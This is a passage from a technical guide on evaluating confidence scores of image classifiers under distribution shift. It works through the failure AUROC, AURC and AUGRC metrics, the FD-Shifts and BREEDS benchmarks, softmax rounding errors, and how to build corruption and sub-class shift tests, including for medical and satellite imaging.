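Seven correct predictions and three failures make 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Score A ranks one failure above all seven correct predictions and the other two below them, so its failure AUROC is 14/21 = 0.667. Score B ranks the failures below three, four and five correct predictions respectively, so its failure AUROC is (3 + 4 + 5)/21 = 0.571.

AURC is the sum of the error rates divided by ten, which is 3.240/10 = 0.324 for score A and 2.077/10 = 0.208 for score B. For AUGRC, the values of F(k) add up to 13 for score A and 15 for score B. The formula averages neighbouring values, which subtracts half of the final value, 3, from each sum and leaves 11.5 and 13.5. Dividing by N² = 100 gives 0.115 and 0.135.

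Lower is better for AURC and AUGRC. Score B is better by AURC, while score A is better by failure AUROC and AUGRC. Score A's AURC is even worse than the 0.300 that random scoring would average here, although score A puts two of the three failures in the last two places.

With so few predictions, the exact method of calculation noticeably affects the values. A plain average of F(k)/N, without averaging neighbours, would raise both AUGRC values by 0.015. The AURC formula in Jaeger and colleagues also averages neighbouring points, so their code would give different values for this example. With thousands of predictions, the differences are small.

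### Where AUGRC comes from

AUGRC depends only on accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

Only the last term remains when the ranking is perfect. The system then accepts all the correct predictions before any failure, so silent failures appear only once coverage exceeds acc. They then rise linearly to 1 − acc, forming a triangle with area (1 − acc)²/2. Each misordered pair adds 1/N² to this area. Score A has seven such pairs and score B has nine, so AUGRC is 0.045 + 0.07 for A and 0.045 + 0.09 for B.

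AUGRC also equals half the probability that two predictions drawn at random are either both failures, or one failure and one correct prediction with the failure scored higher. Traub and colleagues give this interpretation but omit the factor of ½. AUGRC ranges from 0 to ½, and random scores give (1 − acc)/2.

The measure has to account for accuracy because some confidence scores, such as Monte Carlo dropout and DeepGamblers, change which predictions are failures. Failure AUROC does not account for this, so it can rise when a training method causes many extra errors that are easy to spot.

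In Jaeger and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test on unshifted images, ConfidNet had a failure AUROC of 0.889, against 0.875 for the softmax score averaged over Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout averaging raised accuracy from 73.3 to 75.5 per cent. With these figures, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.057 for ConfidNet and 0.053 for dropout, in line with the values Traub and colleagues report. Dropout therefore leaves fewer silent failures on average, even though ConfidNet ranks its own predictions better.

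More than half of each of those AUGRC values comes from the accuracy term, so a builder should also report accuracy and failure AUROC. Otherwise, a reader who sees AUGRC double under a shift cannot tell whether the classifier made more mistakes or the confidence score became worse at detecting them.

### Why a few confident failures dominate AURC

A failure in place t adds 1/k to the error rate at every k from t onwards, so its total contribution to AURC is

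(1/N) · (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

AURC puts much more weight than AUGRC on failures near the top of the confidence ranking. Among ten predictions ranked from most to least confident, moving a failure from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.1, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by about 0.011. Moving a failure down one place always lowers AUGRC by 0.01. In a test set of 9,000 images, a failure ranked first has about 14 times the weight of one ranked halfway down under AURC, and twice the weight under AUGRC.

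A failure with the highest confidence score passes every threshold that accepts any predictions, which is a reason to weight it heavily. AUGRC already gives such a failure more weight than any other, because it counts as silent at every coverage. AURC adds further weight through coverages at which the system accepts only a handful of predictions, and few clinics would run a system that way.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the DeepGamblers score with predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking, yet the entropy score had the better AURC. Much of the difference came from a few of DeepGamblers' 446 failures, including four among the most confident 27 per cent of predictions. The most confident failures of both scores were ambiguous or mislabelled images. It is worth checking these images before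 trusting a small difference in AURC between two scores.

Traub and colleagues then ranked 13 confidence scores on six unshifted test sets, using 500 random resamples of each set to check that the order was stable. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. Some of these changes reflect very small differences, since several scores are almost level. On one test set, five of the 13 have AUGRC values between 0.00686 and 0.00689. The researchers also chose some training settings separately for each measure, but many ranks still change in their table that uses the same settings for both.

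Jaeger and Bungert, who recommended AURC in the earlier work, later helped propose AUGRC. For a new benchmark, AUGRC is the safer main measure, with AURC reported alongside it for comparison with older tables. Both measures weight all coverages equally, including those a clinic would never use. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when the useful range of coverage is known.

### A threshold fixed in advance

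Failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC depend only on the order of the scores within a test set, so they can stay the same even when every score changes. Suppose a new camera raises every confidence score by 0.1. The order of the images stays the same, and so do the three measures. But a threshold of 0.8 now accepts predictions that would have scored between 0.7 and 0.8 with the old camera.

The error guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv, which Jaeger and colleagues saw fail on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, depends on such a fixed threshold. Stated exactly, the method chooses the threshold τ that gives the greatest coverage while satisfying

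P(R > r*) < δ

Here R is the error rate among accepted predictions, r* is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the permitted chance that R exceeds r*. The experiment used ConfidNet as the score, with r* = 0.15 and several values of δ. As the corruption grew stronger, the guarantees failed in order of their δ values.

A smaller δ makes the threshold stricter, which leaves some room for error, but the user can't tell from δ how much corruption that margin can handle. The experiment covers only one score and one kind of shift.

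A benchmark can test other scores and shifts in the same way. The builder sets the threshold on unshifted validation images, keeps it fixed, and applies it to each shifted test set. The results should include coverage as well as errors. If the skin-lesion system from the opening example moves to a new hospital, two possible results show why both figures are necessary:

| Images from | Accepted | Silent failures | Error rate among accepted | Sent to the dermatologist |
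|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 850 | 15 | 1.8% | 150 |
| New hospital, result 1 | 850 | 60 | 7.1% | 150 |
| New hospital, result 2 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 500 |

In result 1, four times as many patients receive a wrong label that nobody checks. In result 2, that number has not changed, but the dermatologist has 350 more images to review. The error rate among accepted predictions has still risen. Traub and colleagues recommend this rate for telling a patient how much to trust an accepted prediction.

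### How FD-Shifts was built

Much of the evidence on confidence scores under shift comes from FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. They trained classifiers on six image collections and tested each under one or more kinds of shift. The table uses the narrow senses of sub-class shift and domain shift and lists them separately, while the original tables combine them.

| Training images | Shifts tested | Smaller network | Runs |
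|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: house numbers | New-class | Small convolutional network | 5 |
| CIFAR-10: tiny photographs, 10 classes | Corruption, new-class | VGG-13 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100: tiny photographs, 100 classes | Corruption, new-class; sub-class in a separate version with broader classes | VGG-13 | 5 |
| iWildCam: wildlife cameras | Domain, new-class | ResNet-50 | 5 |
| CAMELYON-17: tissue slides | Domain | ResNet-50 | 10 |
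| BREEDS Entity-13: everyday objects and animals | Sub-class | ResNet-50 | 2 |

The corruption tests apply 15 types of corruption at five strengths, which turns 10,000 images into 750,000. For the sub-class test on CIFAR-100, the researchers grouped the classes into broader ones and held out one random class from each group. To test new classes, they ran the SVHN and CIFAR classifiers on one another's images and on TinyImageNet, a set of scaled-down ImageNet photographs. They also held out a random 40 per cent of the classes in SVHN and iWildCam.

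Each collection has two classifiers. The smaller is a convolutional network (CNN), which builds features from small areas of the image. The researchers acknowledge that their CNNs are not the best available. The larger is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (ViT) that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. It was pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers then trained it five times on each collection. BREEDS consists of ImageNet photographs, so the ViT's pretraining may have included some of the "unseen" variants. Its BREEDS results are therefore weaker evidence about sub-class shift than the CNN's.

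The CNN comparison covers twelve scores. Three are basic scores, namely the softmax baseline, predictive entropy and the maximum logit. Five come from Monte Carlo dropout: averaged versions of the three basic scores, expected entropy, which averages the entropy of the separate passes, and mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged output minus the expected entropy. The other four are ConfidNet, the method of DeVries and Taylor, and two DeepGamblers scores. The ViT comparison covers nine scores, which are the three basic scores, the five from dropout and the Mahalanobis distance.

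To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same network and training procedure for every score that didn't require its own training. They chose the remaining settings on 1,000 validation images. The number of runs limits what can be concluded from small differences, especially on BREEDS, where the CNN results average only two runs. The researchers used ten runs on CAMELYON-17 because results there varied so much between runs. Their main finding was that no score from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of shifts.

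### A rounding error in the softmax baseline

Rounding can make the softmax baseline look much worse than it is. In the usual 32-bit format, a probability very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the higher logit exceeds the other by about 17. Predictions with gaps of 18 and 25 then receive the same score, and the difference in confidence between them is lost. In 64-bit format, this doesn't happen until the gap reaches about 37.

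Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and the softmax baseline got worse. They then found that 32 bits were not always enough either. The failure AUROC values below, in per cent, are for the softmax baseline on unshifted images:

| Classifier and images | Predictions with rounding errors at 32 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
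| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 69.3 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| ViT, BREEDS | 52.6% | 72.7 | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 92.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |

Rounding affects the ViT most because it is more accurate and more confident, so more of its probabilities round to 1. A new confidence score could appear to beat the baseline by nine points on CIFAR-10 only because its values were not rounded in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this may affect any published comparison that uses a ViT with the softmax baseline.

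They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying the softmax, or dividing them by a constant so that fewer probabilities reach 1. Converting the probabilities after the softmax does not help, because rounding has already removed the differences between them.

Rounding also creates tied scores, which the measuring code has to handle properly. Jaeger and colleagues found that one earlier implementation of AURC treated tied predictions as if they had a definite order, which added noise. Another let the error rate drop to zero below the lowest coverage the scores could produce, which favoured scores with many ties at the top. To check for both faults, a builder can shuffle the test images, which should leave AURC unchanged, and give every prediction the same score, which should make AURC equal to the classifier's overall error rate.

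## Building a test for image corruption

Corruption is the easiest shift to test, because the builder can degrade the images in an existing test set and keep their labels. Most such tests follow the procedure in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). That procedure was designed to measure accuracy, so anyone testing confidence scores has to settle some questions it leaves open.

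### The standard recipe

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that imitate 15 types of image fault, in four groups:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise imitates the uneven arrival of light in a dim scene, and impulse noise gives scattered pixels extreme values. Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, so every photograph gives 75 corrupted copies. The copies of the ImageNet validation photographs make up ImageNet-C, and those of the CIFAR-10 test images make up CIFAR-10-C. The classifier trains without these 15 types, and developers can adjust their methods on four extra types, such as speckle noise and spatter.

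To summarise the results, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each type by those of AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error for type c = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summed over the severities s = 1 to 5

E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption type c at severity s. The final figure is the mean over the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps types that are hard for every network from dominating the mean. A test of confidence scores could replace the error rate with AUGRC and AlexNet with the softmax baseline.

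The 75 copies of a photograph are not independent tests. If the original has a wrong label, for example, so do all its copies. To estimate how much a result could vary by chance, the builder should resample photographs and keep the copies of each one together.

The builder should also split the photographs into validation and test sets before corrupting them. Jaeger and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to choose settings, but their corruption test has 750,000 images (75 × 10,000), so it seems to include corrupted copies of those 1,000. The effect is probably small, because they used the validation images for only a few choices, such as whether to train with dropout.

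### Choosing types and severities

The test should include the kinds of corruption that can occur in the application. Photographs from a wildlife camera may show fog, frost or snow. Those from a skin clinic will not, but some will have motion blur, poor focus, bad lighting or heavy compression.

Satellite images have faults of their own. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a final classification layer, using four collections of satellite and aerial images. They chose three corruptions with different physical causes: cloud and its shadow, motion blur from the moving satellite, and sensor noise. In their noise simulation, a pixel value x becomes

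Poisson(ηx)/η + σε

The first term imitates the random count of light particles and varies more as η gets smaller. The second adds electronic noise of strength σ, where ε is a standard normal random number. The researchers set η and σ separately for each kind of sensor. They added the corruption before normalising the pixel values, because a system in use normalises even degraded images with statistics from its training set.

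Severity levels are harder to choose than corruption types. In the published code for ImageNet-C, JPEG quality is 25 at the mildest level and 7 at the most severe, while ordinary cameras save at around 90. A clinic that stores its photographs at quality 80 would learn little from any of the five levels.

The same severity level is also not equivalent across image collections. Lehmann and colleagues simulate motion blur by smearing every image over 3 to 21 pixels, but a pixel covers a different distance on the ground in each collection. It is better to report the blur width or the JPEG quality than "severity 3".

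Real degraded images are the best guide to severity. The skin clinic can estimate the width of the blur in the blurred photographs in its log and choose artificial blurs that span the same range. It can also photograph some lesions twice, once with a steady camera and once with a moving one. If adding artificial blur to the photographs from the steady camera produces errors and confidence scores much like those for the photographs from the moving camera, the simulation is good enough for this purpose.

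### One average or many results

A single average can hide large differences between corruptions. The encoders in the satellite study had a mean accuracy of 84 per cent on unshifted images, and these accuracies under corruption:

| Corruption | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

The average at severity 3 is 38 per cent, which greatly understates the harm from sensor noise and greatly overstates the harm from motion blur. The ranking of the encoders also changed with the type of corruption. Swin-Tiny, an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs, had the most trustworthy probabilities under cloud but middling ones under motion blur. The FD-Shifts tables give one corruption figure per collection, averaged over severities, so they can't show whether a score works well under noise but badly under blur.

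Averaging equally over severities, like averaging equally over kinds of shift, is a choice of weights. It gives the most corrupted images the same weight as the least corrupted, as if both were equally common.

Testers must also choose whether to calculate failure AUROC on corrupted images alone or on a mixture of clean and corrupted images. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean images and 600 of 1,000 blurred ones correctly, and a confidence score gives every clean image 1 and every blurred image 0. Within either set, all predictions tie, so the failure AUROC is 0.5. On the mixture it is 0.75, because most failures are on blurred images and most correct predictions are on clean ones.

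Both figures are correct. The score helps a clinic that receives clean and blurred images in equal numbers, but it can't separate the blurred images the classifier got wrong from those it got right. A benchmark should therefore report results for each corruption separately, and include results for a mixture only if it states the proportions.

### Does confidence fall when the image gets worse?

One plausible hypothesis is that corruption does limited harm to a confidence score. Degrading an image weakens the features the network extracts, so confidence should fall along with accuracy, and the threshold should reject the additional misclassified images.

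The arithmetic of the last layer partly supports this idea. Each logit is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Ignoring the constants, halving every feature halves the gaps between logits. With two classes, reducing the gap from 4 to 2 lowers the higher probability from 98 to 88 per cent.

But that kind of shrinkage doesn't change which logit is largest, so it can't cause a failure. For the label to change, the features have to move towards another class, and confidence can stay high when they do. One example is the malignant lesion that looked benign after Bungert and colleagues brightened the image. The hypothesis therefore suits corruptions that remove detail better than those that add misleading detail.

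*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study of the question. It used corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, among other data, to examine calibration, the match between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Calibration got worse as corruption increased. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on validation images, worked well on unshifted images but lost much of its benefit under shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks performed best overall under shift.

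Calibration and ranking are different things, though, and a threshold needs only the ranking. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular calibration methods make it harder to separate correct predictions from failures. FD-Shifts measured both properties. These are its results for the softmax baseline, with the figure for unshifted images first and the average under corruption second:

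| Classifier and images | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 94.3 → 72.8 | 93.7 → 86.5 | 0.03 → 0.16 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 98.8 → 93.2 | 94.9 → 92.8 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 91.6 → 77.0 | 90.3 → 87.3 | 0.06 → 0.17 |

Jaeger and colleagues compute the calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. The overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the calibration error. The CNN's mean confidence was therefore at least 91 per cent on unshifted images and at most 89 per cent under corruption, so it fell. If the whole calibration error is overconfidence, which is the usual direction, confidence fell from about 97 to 89 per cent while accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

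The hypothesis is half right for these images. Confidence drops, but much less than accuracy does, and the ranking of predictions gets somewhat worse.

Silent failures still increase a great deal under corruption. With the CNN's figures, the AUGRC formula gives about 0.005 on unshifted images and 0.064 on corrupted ones, nearly thirteen times as much. If failure AUROC had stayed at 93.7 per cent, the value under corruption would have been 0.049. At least three quarters of the increase therefore comes from the extra errors and the rest from worse ranking, so a better confidence score could remove only part of the harm. The calculation is approximate because it applies the formula to averages over severities, but the ViT on CIFAR-10 gives a similar split.

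### How other scores compare

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ConfidNet had the highest failure AUROC of the confidence scores tested on the CNN, at 87.8 per cent. Monte Carlo dropout ranked failures less well, but its higher accuracy made up for this, as it did in the unshifted CIFAR-100 test. Its averaged softmax had an AURC of 0.081, against 0.089 for ConfidNet and 0.093 for the plain softmax baseline.

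For the ViT, by contrast, dropout's AURC was slightly better than the baseline's on unshifted CIFAR-10 images but almost twice as high under corruption, at 0.018 against 0.010. Testing only on unshifted images would have missed this problem. Dropout may not be the cause, because the two versions also used different learning rates, which Jaeger and colleagues chose on unshifted validation images.

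Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score of another kind. It makes six small changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or some noise, and checks whether the predicted label and the confidence stay the same. They prove that a change can flip the label only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where γ is the gap between the two highest logits and ‖Δ‖ is the distance that the change moves the logits. The gap is already known from the original image, so the extra checks are useful only if Δ says something more about whether the prediction is correct. On clean images it said almost nothing. Among predictions with similar gaps, ‖Δ‖ picked out errors with an AUROC of 0.515. For fixed, pretrained CNNs, the consistency score fell 0.057 short of the softmax baseline's AUROC while using 8 to 15 times the computing.

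Under the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the consistency score beat the logit gap, and its advantage grew with the classifier's overconfidence. But the gain did not carry over to families of shift that the researchers had kept out of training. Testing this kind of score on CIFAR-10-C also calls for care because five of the consistency score's six image changes (brightness, Gaussian noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) closely resemble test corruptions.

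### When rejecting predictions stops helping

The satellite study's results are less favourable to confidence scores than those of FD-Shifts. Lehmann and colleagues rejected the 10 per cent of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy improved. The gain shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe. It fell slightly below zero for one encoder under cloud and for three under sensor noise, which means the rejected predictions were correct more often than the accepted ones.

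The shrinking gain is weaker evidence than it looks. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real scores with a perfect one, which accepts every correct prediction before any failure. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the accuracy among accepted predictions at coverage c can be at most

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

At 84 per cent accuracy, a perfect confidence score that rejects a tenth of the predictions raises accuracy to 93.3 per cent, a gain of more than 9 points. Under the heaviest cloud, where accuracy is 15 per cent, it can raise accuracy only to 16.7 per cent, a gain of less than 2 points.

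The study also reports excess AURC, the amount by which a score's AURC exceeds that of a perfect score. This measure depends on accuracy too. For a random score it is −a ln a, so dividing by that value shows how close a real score has come to guessing:

| Images | Mean accuracy | Excess AURC | Random score | Share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 42% |
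| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

The last two columns are rough because they use accuracies averaged over encoders and collections. They still support the study's main point that the ranking gets much worse under corruption, and they suggest that confidence was somewhat useful even under heavy cloud, although a sensible system would reject nearly everything at that level.

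Common methods for repairing confidence scores did little. After temperature scaling, the satellite-trained encoders still had a calibration error of 0.40 under cloud of severity 3. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Rabanser and Papernot, whose experiments include CIFAR-10-C, also found that shift adds a further shortfall. They conclude that rescaling the scores helps little because it rarely changes their order, and recommend training the classifier to handle the shift.

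The satellite study also comes closest to testing the weakened-features hypothesis. For each image, the researchers measured how far corruption moved the features and compared that distance with the confidence score. If larger movements lowered confidence, distance and confidence should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was only about −0.17 for encoders pretrained on everyday photographs and −0.07 for those pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Features from the satellite and aerial encoders moved less under corruption, but 14 per cent of these encoders' test predictions were wrong and highly confident despite a large movement, compared with 6 per cent for the everyday-photograph encoders.

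These results are evidence against the hypothesis, but they aren't conclusive, because features can move far without getting weaker and the analysis covers only one training run per encoder. The features of one encoder, Panopticon, barely moved, yet it was the least overconfident.

In FD-Shifts, the Mahalanobis distance, a score based on features, had a failure AUROC of 86.1 per cent for the ViT on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, against 92.8 per cent for the softmax baseline. This gives little support to Lehmann and colleagues' suggestion that feature-based scores might do better than softmax confidence.

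### Corruptions the classifier has already seen

A corruption test can mislead if the classifier was trained on similarly corrupted images. Developers often train on altered copies of their images, a practice called augmentation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that augmentation helps most when the test corruptions resemble the alterations used in training. They built a set of corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several augmentation methods that had done well on ImageNet-C did worse on the new set.

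The same problem complicates the comparison of satellite encoders. Encoders for everyday photographs often train on blurred and recoloured copies, while many satellite encoders train mainly on cropped, flipped or partly hidden images. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference in overconfidence. The CIFAR classifiers in FD-Shifts trained with slight rotation, flipping and hidden patches, none of which closely resembles the 15 test types.

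If a clinic knows that some of its photographs will be blurred, the developer should include blur in the training images. A test on blurred images then measures performance on a familiar fault, and other corruptions are needed to show how the confidence score behaves on an unfamiliar one. Listing the training augmentations beside the results lets readers see which corruptions were familiar.

When a model is trained on images from the web, nobody can list everything in its training data. *LAION-C* (2025), by Li, Klein and colleagues, argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to such models, because web images already include blur and compression faults. It replaces them with six deliberately strange distortions, such as mosaics and stickers placed over the picture. Many current models found these hard, although the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

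*LAION-C* measures accuracy, but someone building a test can calculate confidence scores on the same images. No camera produces these distortions, so they can test how a score changes on strange images but can't replace corruptions taken from the application.

### Corruptions that change the answer

The method assumes that an image's original label is still correct after the image is corrupted. Lehmann and colleagues left artificial cloud out of their segmentation tests, in which a model labels every pixel, because one dataset has real cloud as a class, so adding cloud would have made its labels wrong.

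Medical images carry a similar risk. Elastic distortion can give a smooth mole an irregular border, which doctors treat as a warning sign of melanoma. A label that a doctor assigned by looking at the original image may then need changing. A label from a biopsy is still correct, but it may no longer match what the image shows.

Severe corruption can also remove all evidence of an image's class. At the highest severity in the satellite study, cloud covers the whole image. Low confidence is then the right response, and a test can fairly penalise high confidence, but accuracy on these images is a poor measure of the classifier's quality. The builder can find the severity at which this begins by showing a sample of corrupted images to people who don't know the original labels, and can then report results for the affected severities separately.

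### Artificial and natural shifts

Researchers disagree about whether artificial corruptions predict what happens under natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Classifiers with higher accuracy on ordinary images usually do better on shifted ones too, so they measured

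effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy expected from the unshifted result

The expected value comes from a curve fitted to standard classifiers. Methods that gave high effective robustness on artificial corruptions gave little or none on natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs or video frames.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* with test images they had newly collected, including paintings and sculptures of familiar objects and a set of naturally blurry photographs. Some augmentation methods improved accuracy on the artworks, and methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur. But the methods did little to improve accuracy on photographs of shopfronts from other countries, and none helped on every shift.

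The two sets of results conflict less than the two conclusions do. Artificial blur resembles real blur, so it is reasonable for gains on one to carry over to the other, but it has much less in common with the differences between shopfronts in different countries. Taori and colleagues asked whether artificial corruptions can stand in for natural shifts in general, and later evidence mostly supports their conclusion. For example, Wiles and colleagues found that the best training method differed between artificial and real images.

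Tests with artificial and real changes agreed in one case involving satellite images. In the artificial tests of Lehmann and colleagues, pretraining on satellite images gave no accuracy advantage over pretraining on ImageNet. They report the same result for eight satellite models on EarthShift, a benchmark with real changes of region, sensor and date. EarthShift does not measure confidence, so the agreement covers only accuracy.

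Evidence about confidence scores is scarcer, but FD-Shifts shows that the best score on corrupted images can be a poor choice for another kind of shift. A CNN trained with the DeepGamblers method and scored by dropout-averaged softmax had the best AURC of twelve scores on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, 0.268 against 0.289 for the softmax baseline. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, the same method's AURC was 0.273, against 0.143 for the baseline. The two tests used different image collections and networks, so the reversal can't be attributed to the kind of shift alone.

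## Building a test for unseen variants of known classes

A test for sub-class shift needs real images of variants that the classifier has never seen, because no filter can turn a photograph of a poodle into one of a Dalmatian. The builder can usually get these images from an existing collection by keeping some variants out of the training set, which often requires no new labels.

### From a class hierarchy to a test

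The usual method comes from BREEDS, the benchmark by Santurkar and colleagues. It starts with a collection whose classes fall into broader groups. These groups, called super-classes, become the labels that the classifier has to predict, and the original classes become the sub-classes. The builder then takes five steps:

1. Group the classes into super-classes, such as "dog" for all the breeds.
2. Pick the same number of sub-classes from each super-class, to keep the labels balanced.
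3. Split the sub-classes of each super-class at random into two sets.
4. Train the classifier on images from the first set, using only the super-class labels.
5. Test it on fresh images from the first set, which form the unshifted test set, and on images from the second set, which show sub-class shift.

Both sets come from the same collection, so they differ little in how people took and labelled the photographs. The random split should also make them about equally hard. A builder can check this by swapping them, training the classifier on the second set and using the first as the unseen set.

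Most of the work in building this test is grouping the classes. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but classes with related meanings can look nothing alike. For example, WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Its branch for dogs is also 25 times the size of its branch for cats, and some classes sit on two branches. Santurkar and colleagues rebuilt the hierarchy by hand. They grouped classes by appearance, put equally specific groups on the same level, gave each class a single parent and dropped the classes that did not fit.

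FD-Shifts uses Entity-13, one of the four BREEDS tasks. Entity-13 has 13 super-classes, including "bird", "furniture" and "mammal". Each super-class has ten sub-classes for training and ten others for testing. The training mammals include Siamese cats, tigers, hippopotamuses and Samoyeds, and the test mammals include pugs, beagles, llamas and armadillos. In FD-Shifts, the classifier trains on 157,120 photographs, and the test sets contain 9,000 photographs of familiar sub-classes and 167,592 of unseen ones.

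Santurkar and colleagues also checked that people can do the task. They showed paid online workers 20 photographs from each of two unnamed super-classes, all from training sub-classes, and asked them to sort 12 new photographs into the two groups. The workers were only slightly less accurate on unseen sub-classes. On the same two-way choice, the best classifier was more accurate than the workers on familiar sub-classes but less accurate on unseen ones. A new benchmark needs this kind of check, because if people can't place the held-out images either, the problem may be how the sub-classes were grouped.

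### The smaller CIFAR-100 version

The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 already come in 20 groups of five. Jaeger and colleagues dropped one of the two overlapping vehicle groups and held out one random sub-class from each of the other 19 groups. They trained the classifier on 38,000 images of the remaining sub-classes and tested it on all 11,400 images of the held-out ones.

This version has no unshifted test set. The published tables show its results beside those of the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, which has 100 labels instead of 19. For the CNN with the softmax baseline, accuracy is 75.1 per cent in the unshifted column and 56.5 per cent in the sub-class column, but the difference does not measure the effect of the shift, because the figures come from two different classifiers. An unshifted test set would be easy to add. CIFAR-100 has 100 official test images per class, so the 76 familiar sub-classes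 would supply 7,600 images.

The test's 11,400 images also come from only 19 held-out sub-classes, so misclassifying every image in one sub-class lowers accuracy by 5.3 points. To estimate the margin of error, the builder should resample sub-classes rather than single images and repeat the experiment with other sub-classes held out.

### Diagnoses as sub-classes

Medical datasets often record more detail than the classifier has to predict. In the skin-lesion test by Bungert and colleagues, for example, the recorded lesion type serves the same purpose as the dog breed. If the types have not been grouped, Santurkar and colleagues point out that someone can group them by hand, and that the effort depends on the number of classes, not the number of images.

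The builder has to remove the held-out type from the validation images as well as the training images, or the threshold will be set using images of that type. Each label also needs several types left in training. A collection with four benign and three malignant types allows 12 ways to hold out one of each, and repeating the training for several of them shows how much the result depends on which types are held out.

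If one hospital supplied most of the images of the held-out lesion type, the test mixes sub-class shift with domain shift. To avoid this, the familiar and unseen types should come from the same hospitals in similar proportions. A variant can't be held out if nobody has recorded it, as with the untreated pneumothorax cases.

### What happens to the softmax baseline

FD-Shifts gives these results for Entity-13, with familiar sub-classes first and unseen ones second:

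| Classifier | Confidence score | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Softmax baseline | 92.7 → 63.6 | 93.8 → 78.0 |
| ViT | Softmax baseline | 97.9 → 75.9 | 94.3 → 78.2 |
| ViT | Mahalanobis distance | 97.9 → 75.9 | 85.2 → 63.4 |

The ViT makes far fewer errors than the CNN on unseen sub-classes, but its softmax score is no better at ranking them. The resulting AUGRC is 0.117 for the CNN and 0.069 for the ViT. The ViT therefore leaves fewer silent failures, almost entirely because it is more accurate.

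Worse ranking accounts for a larger share of the increase in AUGRC here than it did under corruption. If the CNN's failure AUROC had stayed at 93.8 per cent, its AUGRC would have risen from 0.007 to 0.081 instead of 0.117. About a third of the CNN's increase therefore comes from worse ranking, as does over 40 per cent of the ViT's. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the share was at most a quarter. The comparison is rough because the image collections differ, but it suggests that a better confidence score would help more on unseen variants than on corrupted images.

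None of the scores in FD-Shifts achieves that gain. On the CNN, all twelve have a failure AUROC between 75.9 and 78.6 per cent. Each figure comes from only two training runs, so the order of the scores means little. On the ViT, the Mahalanobis distance reaches only 57.6 per cent on the held-out CIFAR-100 sub-classes, not far above guessing, while the softmax baseline reaches 81.8 per cent.

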